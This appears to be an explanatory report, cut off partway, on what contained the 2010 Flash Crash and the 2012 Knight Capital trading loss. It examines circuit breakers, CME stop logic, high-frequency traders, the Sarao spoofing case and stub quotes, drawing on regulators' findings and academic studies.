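# What Contained the 2010 Flash Crash and the 2012 Knight Capital Loss

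## What happened in the two episodes, and what would count as containing them?

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a collapse and recovery of US share prices within about twenty minutes. The Knight Capital loss of 1 August 2012 was a software failure at one stockbroker, which lost more than $460 million on unintended trades. Automated trading was central to both episodes and neither turned into a wider financial crisis, so people who discuss the risks of automation cite them as failures that stayed contained. What contained them is much less clear. Some safeguards halted trading, the exchanges cancelled some trades, people stepped in, and the firms that lost money had capital to lose. The programs involved could also only place and cancel orders. Any of these might explain why the harm stopped where it did, and the explanation need not be the same for both episodes.

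### Orders, futures and clearing

An exchange keeps an order book for each share, which lists the prices and quantities at which people are willing to buy or sell. A trader joins the book with a limit order, an instruction to trade at a stated price or better, which may never find a match. A market order is an instruction to trade at once at the best price available, whatever that price is. Suppose buyers are bidding for 500 shares at $9.99 and another 500 at $9.98, and the only bid below those is a placeholder at one cent. A market order to sell 1,200 shares uses up both real bids and then sells the last 200 shares for two dollars in total. Traders call the placeholder a stub quote. A dealer who must quote a price at all times may post one without expecting anybody to trade on it.

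A stop-loss order stays inactive until the price falls to a level the investor has chosen, then becomes a market order to sell. It protects the investor in a slow decline, but in a fast one, each triggered sale can push the price down to the next investor's trigger.

The imaginary share was short of liquidity, the supply of orders that lets others trade immediately without moving the price much. Liquidity can vanish even while trading is heavy, as it did in the market for index futures on 6 May 2010. An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, so an investor can bet against the whole market, or insure against its fall, with a single sale. The most important one here is the E-mini, which follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, put that day's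 trading at 5.7 million E-mini contracts, 28% of them in the hour that contained the crash. Yet there were many more orders to sell than to buy in the 15 minutes before 2:45 p.m., according to CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the US regulators for futures and for shares.

Traders keep the prices of futures and shares moving together. Mary Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, described the link to Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. Investors who think the market is too high often sell futures first, because that is simpler than selling shares in hundreds of companies. Arbitrage traders compare the two prices, and when futures fall, they sell the underlying shares because they expect share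 prices to follow. A fall or recovery in Chicago futures therefore reaches the New York exchanges almost immediately.

Much of this happens without human involvement. A high-frequency trader is a firm whose computers trade very often, hold positions briefly and end the day with almost none. One such firm can make more than a million trades in a day. Schapiro cited estimates that often attributed half or more of US share trading to these firms, though she noted that the term has no settled definition. In ordinary conditions they supply much of the market's liquidity. Some of them had no duty to keep doing so, and their owners may program the algorithms to shut down when prices no longer follow the patterns in the historical data.

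After a trade, the buyer and seller must exchange the money and the shares, which in those years took up to three days. In the meantime, a clearing house stands between them and guarantees the trade. Its members post margin, which is money to cover possible losses, and if a member fails, the clearing house must complete that member's trades. Brokers must also hold net capital, a minimum amount of liquid funds set by rule, and a broker that falls below the minimum must stop operating. One firm's losses could spread through these arrangements to other firms, a process economists call contagion.

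### 6 May 2010 and 1 August 2012

Stocks were already down on the day of the Flash Crash, with traders worried about Greek government debt. At 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was 3.9% below its previous close. At 2:47 it was down 9.16%. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and closed down 3.20%, according to figures Schapiro gave five days later. The E-mini fell and recovered in close step with the shares, and its trading paused automatically for five seconds near the bottom. Some shares fell much further than the index. Procter & Gamble dropped by about 37%, and one share that opened above $40 traded at a penny before closing above $40 again.

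Knight Capital accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to market. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the router ran 212 customer orders through obsolete code that did not register when an order was complete, so it kept sending child orders. In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for every customer order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions. These numbers come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

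The two episodes did different kinds of harm. The 2010 crash distorted prices across the whole market, although the CFTC and SEC staff found that about 86% of securities never traded as much as 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price. The losses fell on people who sold at the bottom, and on some who bought there but had their trades cancelled by the exchanges. In 2012 the price disturbance was much smaller. The SEC counted 75 stocks in which Knight made up more than a fifth of the volume and the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, Knight made up over half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. But nearly all of the measurable loss fell on Knight itself, pushing it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

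Which episode was worse depends on whether one worries more about falling prices or lost capital. The 2010 crash looks like the larger event, since an index fell 9% before rebounding. But days after the Knight loss, the Wall Street Journal reported that experts thought it the bigger concern for regulators because of the capital lost. The passage appears in *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012) by Better Markets, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules and so had its own reasons to stress the point. The disagreement is still real, because prices can recover in minutes while lost capital has to be replaced.

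### Four senses of containment

"Containment" here means whatever kept the harm from growing, which includes four things that should be kept distinct. The first is stopping the process, as when someone switches off the faulty program or an exchange suspends the market in which it trades. The second is limiting prices, so that trading continues only within bounds. The third is reversing trades, which exchanges do by cancelling them afterward. The fourth is absorbing losses, which means that whoever bears them has enough capital to pay without passing them on.

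A safeguard can succeed at one of these and be useless for the rest. Suppose the imaginary share now trades at $10, and a broker's faulty program starts buying 100 shares every second. The exchange's only safeguard is to refuse any trade above $11. The price soon climbs to $11 and stays there, as the rule's designers intended, but the program keeps buying. After ten minutes the broker has paid close to $660,000 for 60,000 shares. When the buying ends, the price falls back to $10 and the shares are worth $600,000. The loss of almost $60,000 exceeds the broker's $50,000 of capital, so the broker is insolvent and its clearing house has to cover the remainder.

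In the same example, an employee who pulled the plug after one minute would have kept the loss below $6,000. An exchange that cancelled every trade would have spared the broker the whole loss, but the people who had sold at $11 would have lost gains they thought were theirs, and some might already have spent the money on other shares. Reversing trades mostly moves a loss from one party to another. Schapiro raised this difficulty about 2010, saying that buyers who stepped in as prices fell took a real risk and got no reward where the exchanges cancelled their trades.

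### Testing the explanations

The usual candidates for what limited the harm are the narrowness of the algorithms, trading halts and price limits, cancelled trades, human intervention, and the capital of those who bore the loss. It is easy to tell a plausible story for any of them after the event. Three questions help to discipline the stories:

1. Was the safeguard in force on the day, in the market where the trouble was?
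2. Did it act, and did it do so before the harm had run its course?
3. What would probably have happened without it?

The market-wide circuit breaker shows how much we can learn from the first two questions. Under the rule in force on 6 May 2010, all US share trading would halt if the Dow fell 10%, 20% or 30% from the previous day's close. By Schapiro's figures, the index stopped about 91 points short of the 10% threshold. Crossing it would not have halted trading anyway, because after 2:30 p.m. a halt required a fall of at least 20%. The breaker was not triggered, so it did not end the fall.

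The third question is harder, and official statements tend not to address it. A day after the regulators' staff published their final account, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the exchange company CME Group (2010) declared that its automatic controls had "operated as designed and were effective". It is on record that the controls operated, but calling them effective is a claim about what would have happened without them, and CME's own market was under scrutiny. Compliance Week's *There's always a silver lining, right?* quotes Schapiro making a similar claim in August 2012, that measures adopted after the flash crash "helped to limit" the impact of Knight's error. She could point to halts in individual shares and to clear rules on which trades the exchanges could cancel, but neither shows how much worse the morning would have been without them, and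 a regulator has some interest in its new rules having worked.

One possible answer to the third question is that a safeguard did harm. On 6 May the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automatically slowed trading in many falling shares, while other exchanges carried on. Some market participants thought the slowdown gave buyers time to arrive, while others thought it sent sell orders to places with fewer buyers. The CFTC and SEC staff left the matter open in their preliminary findings.

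Two of the candidates, narrowness and human intervention, fit the test less neatly. Narrowness is a property of a program, so "did it act?" has no clear meaning for it. Whether it contained the episodes depends almost entirely on the third question, which is what a less narrow program could have done in the same position that these could not. People certainly acted on both days, but an intervention counts as containment only if it came in time and pushed in the right direction.

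### Which safeguards existed on each day

Regulators changed the rules substantially between the two episodes, partly in response to the flash crash, so a safeguard available in 2012 may not have been in place in 2010. In the table, the "single-stock circuit breaker" halts trading in one stock on all venues after a sharp price move, and the "market access rule" requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous or excessive orders before they reach an exchange.

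| Safeguard | What it can do | 6 May 2010 | 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Stop the process | In force (adopted 1988) | In force, same thresholds |
| CME stop logic (a pause of a few seconds) | Stop the process | In force for futures | Futures only; Knight's orders were in shares |
| CME price bands and order-size limits | Limit prices and order size | In force for futures | Futures only; Knight's orders were in shares |
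| NYSE slow-down points | Slow the process on one exchange | In force | Probably still in force |
| Single-stock circuit breaker | Stop the process | Not in force (approved 10 June 2010) | In force |
| Ban on stub quotes | Limit prices | Not in force | In force (from December 2010) |
| Limit up-limit down | Limit prices | Not in force | Not in force (approved 31 May 2012, began April 2013) |
| Cancellation of clearly erroneous trades | Reverse trades | In force, cut-off chosen case by case | In force, under clearer rules approved in September 2010 |
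| Market access rule | Stop the process | Only a proposal | In force (compliance from July 2011) |
| Net capital, margin and clearing houses | Absorb losses | In force | In force |

Limit up-limit down, which keeps each share's trades within a moving price band, cannot explain either outcome because it was not in force on either day. The SEC approved the rule two months before the Knight loss (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012, *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*). The exchanges had until 4 February 2013 to install it (Retirement Income Journal, 2012, *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility*), and the start was then delayed until April. The same approval covered a more sensitive market-wide circuit breaker, which also came too late for both episodes.

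The SEC had approved the single-stock breakers as a pilot, and White & Case's *SEC Approves New Exchange Rules Addressing Extraordinary Stock and Market Volatility* gives their expiry date as 31 July 2012, the day before Knight's router failed. The regulators must have extended the pilot, because Schapiro said in a statement that week that the breakers halted shares on 1 August. The breakers therefore pass the first question for 2012 and, for at least some shares, the second.

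The market access rule had little effect at Knight, even though it had applied to the firm for more than a year by August 2012. It required automatic controls that would block orders once the firm passed a preset limit on its exposure. The SEC found that Knight had a tool that showed staff the firm's positions after trades had happened, but the tool was not linked to anything that could stop the next order.

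## What ended the fall in stock index futures on 6 May 2010?

The E-mini reached its low for the day at 2:45:28 p.m., in the same second that the exchange's stop logic suspended trading. Trading resumed five seconds later, and by 2:55 the price was back where it had been before the sharp fall began. The largest seller in the market kept selling for about five more minutes while the price rose, so even if the pause caused the recovery, as the timing suggests, a full explanation must also account for where the buyers came from.

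### A sale paced by volume

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in shares it already held. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, name the company as Waddell & Reed. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. The company's algorithm aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

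The pacing rule helps explain what followed more than the order's size does. This trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before, as CFTC and SEC staff noted in their preliminary findings. Selling faster when volume is heavy makes sense if heavy volume means many willing buyers. It works badly when the buyers resell almost at once, because the algorithm then counts the same contract several times.

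Suppose the other traders in a market trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume first sells 900 contracts. If the buyers keep those contracts, volume rises to 10,900 and the program sells 981 in the next minute. Its sales soon level off at about 989 a minute.

If each contract instead changes hands six times, counting the program's own sale, before it reaches a buyer who keeps it, the first 900 contracts add 5,400 to volume, so the program sells 1,386 in the second minute. Its sales level off at about 1,957 a minute, nearly twice the previous rate. If each contract changes hands twelve times, the program sells 900 in the first minute, then 1,872, 2,922 and 4,056 in the next three, and its sales keep accelerating until it has nothing left to sell.

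Let *V* be the other traders' volume in one minute, *s* the program's sales in that minute, and *m* the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within the minute. The program's sales in the next minute are then 0.09(*V* + *ms*). Sales settle at 0.09*V*/(1 − 0.09*m*) if *m* is 11 or less, and grow without limit if *m* is higher.

Actual volume rose steeply that afternoon. The volumes below come from CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), which the exchange company published four days after the crash. The last column is calculated from these volumes and is not a record of what the program sold.

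| Time (p.m., Eastern) | E-mini contracts traded | 9% of an average minute's volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 1,330 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 2,911 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 4,458 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 4,970 |

At the rate in the first row, the company would have needed about 56 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts, but it finished in about 19. By the time of the pause it had sold about 35,000, a little less than a strict 9% of these volumes. The figures don't show how much of the volume the program set off and how much frightened investors would have created anyway, so the strength of the feedback remains uncertain.

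Sources also disagree about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the program never submitted orders that would trade immediately. If so, it would have waited in the queue for buyers instead of using up their bids, making it a less convincing cause of the fall. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen's study, also called *The Flash Crash*, used trading data from the company itself and found that half its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders. Those data are more direct evidence than an outside firm could get from the public price feed.

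The CME also capped a single E-mini order at 2,000 contracts, to catch typing errors, and rejected any sell order priced more than 12 index points below the last trade. The program could stay within both limits by entering many modest orders that pushed the price down in small steps.

### Where the contracts went

The first buyers were high-frequency traders and other intermediaries, investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrage traders. The arbitrage traders bought E-minis and sold shares, or units of a fund that tracks the same index, passing the selling pressure on to the stock market.

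The most detailed evidence on these buyers comes from another study titled *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. Two of the four authors had been employees of the CFTC, the futures regulator, and the other two had been contractors there. They used confidential records that identified the buying and selling accounts in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, covering more than 15,000 accounts.

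They sorted the accounts by behaviour. An intraday intermediary was an account that, over the three days before the crash, met three conditions:

- it traded at least 10 contracts on one of the days;
- its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its volume;
- its position during the day typically strayed from that end point by no more than 0.5% of its volume.

The 16 busiest of these accounts were classified as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. About 189 Market Makers were active on an average day. Accounts whose net sales or purchases were at least 15% of their volume for the day were classified as Fundamental Sellers or Buyers, and probably included most large investors with longer horizons. The remaining accounts, except very small ones, were Opportunistic Traders and probably included many arbitrage traders.

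The paper assigned accounts to the two groups of intermediaries based on their trading on the earlier days, so an account that behaved strangely on 6 May stayed in its group. Grouping accounts by their trading on 6 May would have removed the behaviour under study.

Of the intermediaries, the High Frequency Traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. Between 2:32 and the pause, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought, several times what the intermediaries were prepared to hold. The Opportunistic Traders took most of this excess. It was close to the 35,000 contracts that the mutual fund company had sold by then, so the other long-term investors must have roughly balanced one another. That doesn't mean the price would have held without the company's selling program, since others might have traded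 differently at other prices.

A firm that trades constantly but will hold only a small position has to sell soon after it buys. If the buyer is a similar firm, it soon sells the contract too. The regulators' staff called this a "hot potato" effect. High Frequency Traders accounted for 28.57% of E-mini volume on the day of the crash, equivalent to more than 1.3 million contracts, but their net holdings never exceeded about 4,000. Volume was therefore a very poor measure of how many contracts traders were willing to hold, yet the selling program set its pace by volume alone.

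To see whether these firms behaved differently under stress, Kirilenko and colleagues measured how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second, and tested whether that relationship changed during the fall. They found almost no change for the High Frequency Traders, but a change for the Market Makers that was statistically significant at the 1% level.

The usual trading of High Frequency Traders could still do damage in an abnormal market. On the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of the sales that hit a standing bid. Their share was about 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid dropped to a lower price, and 15% of the first 100 sold at the new price. So they tended to use up the last of the bids at one price and then sell much less at the next. The pattern was similar on 6 May, when fewer new bids were arriving to replace the ones they took.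 Shortly before the pause, they also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell considerably further during that selling. The Market Makers kept theirs until after the pause.

The study became less critical of these firms over time. In a May 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses had made it worse. In a May 2014 draft, they wrote that the firms had contributed to the crash by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. In the final version, they emphasised that the firms' trading pattern had not changed. These statements are compatible, but someone who read only the last might think the firms had been harmless. CME Group went further and suggested that the firms had helped to keep the market up. The sale of 2,000 contracts just before the low is evidence against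 this, at least for the most important seconds.

By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini's order book, under 1% of the amount at the start of the day. An average of about 825 contracts had traded each second over the previous five minutes. The gap between the best bid and the best offer widened to 6.5 index points, or 26 times the smallest price step. Six accounts that had been supplying liquidity did a shrinking share of the trading, and CFTC and SEC staff found that some active traders had partially withdrawn.

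### How the five-second pause worked

Stop logic exists to prevent stop-loss orders from setting one another off. On the E-mini it worked as follows:

1. After a trade, the exchange's computer worked out whether the new price would activate any waiting stop orders.
2. It then worked out how far the price would move if those orders traded against the orders in the book.
3. If the price would move more than 6 index points (24 ticks), the computer suspended trading before the stop orders could execute.
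4. For five seconds traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place.
5. The market reopened with the same kind of auction that started each trading day. The auction set an opening price, and normal trading continued from there.

Suppose the last trade, at 1,060, activates stop orders to sell 1,200 contracts. If buyers are bidding for 3,000 contracts between 1,060 and 1,058, the stop orders can trade, the price falls by at most 2 points, and the market stays open. If buyers are bidding for only 500 contracts between 1,060 and 1,054, the remaining 700 would have to be sold below 1,054, and the market pauses.

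The rule therefore responds to a fall that is about to happen, however far the price has already dropped. The E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause without triggering it. That was roughly nine times the 6-point range, but the price fell in small steps, with some buyers at each one. The pause came only when the order book had become so thin that a batch of stop orders would have pushed the price beyond that range.

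Aldrich and colleagues found that orders on the Nasdaq exchange, whose computers are in New Jersey, took as little as 7 or 8 milliseconds to respond to price changes in Chicago that day. The five-second pause lasted more than 600 times as long as these fastest reactions. It gave slower traders, including human ones, at least a chance to enter orders that a fast seller would not immediately take.

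### Did the pause turn the price?

The pause applied in the right market and took effect before the stop orders could drive the E-mini any lower. It is harder to establish what would have happened without it. The exchange's computer had calculated that the waiting stop orders would push the price down by more than 6 points, which was nearly 0.6% at the day's low of 1,056. It is fairly certain that the pause kept those orders from trading against an almost empty book, but less certain that it also caused the recovery. CME Group made that claim cautiously, writing that stop logic had "arguably" worked very well by mustering liquidity, which then led to the rebound.

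The order book gives that claim some support. Aldrich and colleagues reconstructed its ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, millisecond by millisecond. Sell orders had heavily outnumbered buy orders in the half hour before the crash. After the pause, the ratio returned to its earlier level, and then buy orders came to outnumber sell orders, although the readings were scattered. Kirilenko and colleagues couldn't have seen this because their records covered only completed trades.

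But the mutual fund company kept selling after the pause. It still had about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts to sell when trading reopened, and it finished at about 2:51. It sold more contracts after the pause than before it, in less than half the time. The pause also did little to break the feedback between trading volume and the company's selling pace. Five seconds without trades removes about 8% of one minute's volume, and the next five-minute period was the busiest of the half hour. Whatever made the price rise therefore had to outweigh faster selling by the company.

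Not every potential buyer used the pause to come back, and several active traders left just after it was triggered. High Frequency Traders' holdings also moved with the price somewhat differently during the recovery than before, although the differences, taken together, were too weak to rule out chance. The firms that normally supplied liquidity fastest probably did not lead the recovery.

The timing poses a further problem because, according to Aldrich and colleagues, the market kept drifting down for about 15 seconds after the E-mini reopened before it turned. They also describe the rebound as almost immediate, perhaps because 15 seconds is too short to see on a chart of the whole afternoon. CME Group puts the low in the futures at the moment the pause was triggered, so the later slide may have been mostly in the fund that tracks the index. If the pause brought buyers back, they seem to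 have needed a little longer than five seconds to make a difference.

The links between markets also worked badly after the pause. Until 2:45:28, orders on Nasdaq followed the E-mini's price as usual. For the next eight minutes, Aldrich and colleagues could find no such response. For about three of those minutes, buyers of the index fund consistently paid more than the E-mini's price implied, at times by five or more index points. Arbitrage traders would ordinarily have bought the futures and sold the fund almost at once. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that these traders had reached their position limits after buying futures and selling shares throughout the fall.

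They conclude that the pause "may not have been fully beneficial". This is weak evidence against the pause, because Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that prices in the two markets diverged at 2:44:27, a minute before it began. The pause can't have caused the divergence, though it may have prolonged it.

Aldrich and colleagues also propose a different trigger for the recovery. From 2:42:45, some off-exchange trades in the index fund reached the public price feed late and mixed with current ones, so the feed jumped between old and new prices. Firms whose algorithms detected this might have withdrawn until they knew which price was right. At 2:46:18 the delays reached 90 seconds, the point at which the rules required firms to label the trades as late, and the confusion ended.

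The delays began at roughly the same time as the steep fall, but their end matches the end of the fall less well. The paper puts the market's turn at about 2:45:48, half a minute before the labels appeared. It suggests that a brief gap in the late reports may have been enough to end the fall, and that the pause in Chicago may have accidentally caused that gap. It calls the idea preliminary and tenuous, and accepts that the delays may simply have been a symptom of frantic trading.

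Another, simpler explanation is that buyers came because the price was low. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a theory by the economists Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, in which a sudden excess of sell orders is more than the usual dealers can absorb. More buyers then appear only once the price has dropped far enough to compensate them for the risk. On 6 May a buyer could get the index about 5% cheaper than a few minutes earlier, with no news to justify the difference. The theory implies that the fall would have ended by itself at some price, though perhaps a much lower one.

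A simulation by Aldrich and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Two simulated high-frequency traders respond to any run of price falls by selling more, while a third trader represents everybody else and buys and sells at random. In the model, a crash is a price move of 5% within about a minute. When the third trader had 80% of the opportunities to act, none of 100 simulated markets crashed. At 50%, 53 crashed, and at 0.1% all of them did. Tilting the third trader's orders towards selling in the 50% case, to imitate the mutual fund company, raised the number of crashes from 53 to 68. Aldrich and colleagues don't claim that real firms follow such crude rules, and the model doesn't include a pause. But the results suggest that a fall of this kind depends on the absence of ordinary buyers, so a pause would help only if it brought them back.

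Earlier pauses could in principle show whether the 2010 pause was necessary for the recovery. Stop logic had suspended trading in the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008, in conditions that the CFTC and SEC staff considered similar. A proper test would compare what prices did after those pauses with what they did at equally thin moments when the market stayed open, but the staff's summary establishes only that the pauses happened. They did not end the market's decline that autumn, when plenty of bad news gave buyers reason to stay away. A pause is therefore not enough to produce a lasting recovery, but the 2008 record doesn't show whether one was necessary in 2010.

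Most likely, the low price attracted buyers and the pause helped some of them to buy in time. A buyer who would gladly pay 5% less still has to notice the price, check that it isn't an error, and enter an order before the next wave of selling. The five-second pause would have been much less likely to reverse the fall if buyers had seen a good reason for it.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel before they trade. According to the criminal complaint, his program typically placed 600 contracts for sale at each of four prices, from the fourth to the seventh best in the E-mini's order book. The 2,400 contracts made it look as if many people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and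 wire fraud in November 2016, but his plea does not establish how much his orders moved the price on 6 May.

Some evidence in the order book fits the accusation. Aldrich and colleagues found that the excess of sell orders before the crash was deep in the book, while orders at the four best prices on each side looked fairly balanced. To test whether such an excess predicts a fall, they compared the imbalance in each five-second interval with the price change in the next, across 34 trading days.

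An extra 2,400 contracts at the prices Sarao used was associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent), while the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. The association was statistically significant only when the sample included the day of the crash. The order book had looked similarly lopsided on several days without a crash in late April and early May.

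An average over mostly calm days may understate the effect of the same orders in a fragile market. The paper concedes that some algorithms might have treated the deep sell orders as a warning signal and left the market, and that nobody can now disprove this. It still argues that Sarao is highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' original explanation, a nervous market and one very large sale, is sufficient.

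David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, measured "toxic" order flow, meaning orders likely to cause losses for whoever takes the other side. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary, they found abnormal levels of it in the hours before the crash. This would help to explain why so few buyers were left by 2:45, and it is compatible with both the mutual fund company's sale and Sarao's orders having made the fall worse.

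Stop logic depended on the waiting stop orders and the bids left to fill them, so it would have paused the market at the same point whoever had driven the buyers away. The Sarao case matters for how often the market might need such a pause. If one trader with 2,400 contracts of false orders could help empty the order book, the conditions for another crash were much easier to create than a $4.1 billion sale would suggest.

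## Why did some shares fall to a penny despite the exchanges' safeguards?

Shares of Procter & Gamble and Accenture kept falling after index futures began to recover at 2:45:28 p.m. Accenture, a consulting firm, briefly traded at one cent, down from about $40. Sellers were still trading against stub quotes in some shares between 2:50 and 2:55. The share markets had several safeguards in force that afternoon, but none could stop trading in a single falling share on every exchange at once.

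### How widely the damage spread

Most shares fell about as far as the index did, but about 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price, some of them to a cent. In their final report, CFTC and SEC staff found that over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price. The absurd prices therefore came from a small amount of trading, in shares with hardly any buyers left.

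Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like shares, were affected most. They made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more, according to the staff's preliminary findings. More than a quarter of all ETFs temporarily lost over half of their 2 p.m. price. One large fund company told the SEC that 14 of its US share funds had traded at 15 cents or less, five of them at a cent or less.

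Those prices can't have reflected what the funds owned. A fund that holds a broad range of shares is worth their combined value, and the broad market had fallen by less than a tenth. The fund companies reported no significant problems in running the funds that day, and ETFs that held bonds mostly escaped severe falls. The trouble seems to have come from the share market. A dealer who buys units of a falling ETF often sells futures or the underlying shares to offset the risk. The staff suspected that some dealers could no longer do this when prices were moving so violently, which would have given them a good reason to stop bidding.

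### From $40 to one cent

Procter & Gamble's lowest trade was at $39.37, according to *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* (2011), a paper in the *Review of Futures Markets*. Schapiro first estimated the fall at 37%. Nine days later, she revised it to 36% in her Senate testimony, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), which implies a starting price of about $61.50. The fall was enormous for a large, stable company, but somebody was still willing to pay $39.37. In Accenture, by contrast, market orders used up every serious bid and reached the stub quote.

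Many of these market orders probably came from stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order becomes a market order once the price reaches the investor's trigger, and a recovery in the futures a few seconds later does not cancel it. Suppose an investor owns 100 shares worth $40 each and has a stop-loss order at $36. If the only bid left is a stub quote at a cent, the investor gets one dollar for all 100 shares. A stop-limit order, which becomes a limit order at the trigger, would have avoided this. With a limit of $35, the shares would have stayed unsold, and the investor would still have owned them when the price recovered. But in a lasting decline, the investor could be stuck with shares worth much less than $35, a risk that an ordinary stop-loss order reduces by selling at whatever price is available.

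Dealers had to keep quoting prices so that there would always be a buyer, but the rules did not require those prices to be realistic. A dealer who wanted to stop trading could comply by bidding one cent. Schapiro thought people would probably have refused to carry out the resulting trades, whereas the automated systems followed their instructions regardless of the price.

Much of the selling at these prices came from short sellers, who sell borrowed shares and must buy them back later. Among trades the exchanges later canceled, CFTC and SEC staff found that short sales made up about 70% of executions against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% in the next five minutes. It is hard to see why anyone would bet on a further fall from one cent, but some of these sales may have originated as retail customers' sell orders. A dealer handling such an order can sell on an exchange first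 and buy the customer's shares a moment later, which makes the exchange sale a short sale.

The SEC had already adopted a rule restricting short selling in any share that had fallen 10% from the previous day's close. The rule might have prevented many of these trades, but firms did not have to comply until November 2010, months after the May crash.

The link between futures and shares didn't stop Accenture's fall, partly because it worked badly for about eight minutes after the futures pause. Even when the link works, it ties futures to the index as a whole. An arbitrage trader who buys a basket of 500 companies places only a small order in each, which does little to support a share when frightened investors are selling and the regular dealers have gone.

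### Why the market-wide circuit breaker could not have acted

The market-wide circuit breaker depended on the size of the fall and the time of day. A halt would have covered shares, options on shares and share-index futures everywhere in the US. The exchanges had last updated the thresholds in 1998.

| Fall in the Dow | Time reached (Eastern) | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Before 2:00 p.m. | One hour |
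| 10% | 2:00–2:30 p.m. | 30 minutes |
| 10% | After 2:30 p.m. | None |
| 20% | Before 1:00 p.m. | Two hours |
| 20% | 1:00–2:00 p.m. | One hour |
| 20% | After 2:00 p.m. | Rest of the day |
| 30% | Any time | Rest of the day |

When the Dow hit its low of 9,872.57 at 2:47 p.m., down 9.16%, the threshold that mattered was a 20% fall, to about 8,695 on Schapiro's figures. The Dow was still nearly 1,180 points above that level and had covered less than half the distance to it from the previous close. The same fall 20 minutes earlier would have been a near miss, because the threshold was a smaller percentage then.

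A halt at 2:47 might not have been an improvement. A 20% fall at that hour would have closed the markets until the next day, leaving prices near their lowest point overnight. Funds and lenders might then have had to use the crash prices, and investors would have had all night to worry about what those prices meant. Instead, trading was stable again by the 4 p.m. close, and the ETFs could value their investments at sensible prices. A halt of a few minutes would have carried less risk, but the rule didn't provide for one.

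The breaker was also poorly suited to protecting a company like Accenture, because it tracked only the 30 companies in the Dow. Any other share could fall to a cent without moving that index. The rule was a response to the crash of October 1987, when US shares lost 22.6% in a day, and it worked much better for a long, general decline than for a few minutes of chaos in particular shares.

### The dispute over slowing trading on the NYSE

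The New York Stock Exchange's safeguard for individual shares was to stop matching orders automatically when a share's price moved too far too quickly, typically by 1% to 3% within 30 seconds. The price that triggered this was called a "liquidity replenishment point". Automatic matching stopped even if people were already bidding at prices beyond that point. A designated market maker, the dealer responsible for the share on the exchange, then looked for more buyers before automatic trading resumed. A share that kept falling could stay in this slower trading for an extended period, or return to automatic trading and hit the next trigger almost at once.

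Procter & Gamble reached its trigger at 2:45:52 and Accenture at 2:46:10, according to *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010*. These times are somewhat uncertain, because the paper also puts the E-mini's low at 2:34:28, exactly eleven minutes too early, which is probably a typing error. If the other times are right, both shares set off the slow-down within 42 seconds of the start of the futures pause.

Slowing a share on the NYSE had once meant slowing most of the trading in it. The exchange handled 79.1% of trading in its listed shares in 2005, but only 25.1% by 2009. On 6 May the other exchanges carried on at full speed. The federal trade-through rule normally stops an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, so exchanges pass orders on to whichever has the best price. But the rule protects only prices that are available immediately, so during an NYSE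 slow-down the other exchanges were free to trade at prices below the NYSE's bids.

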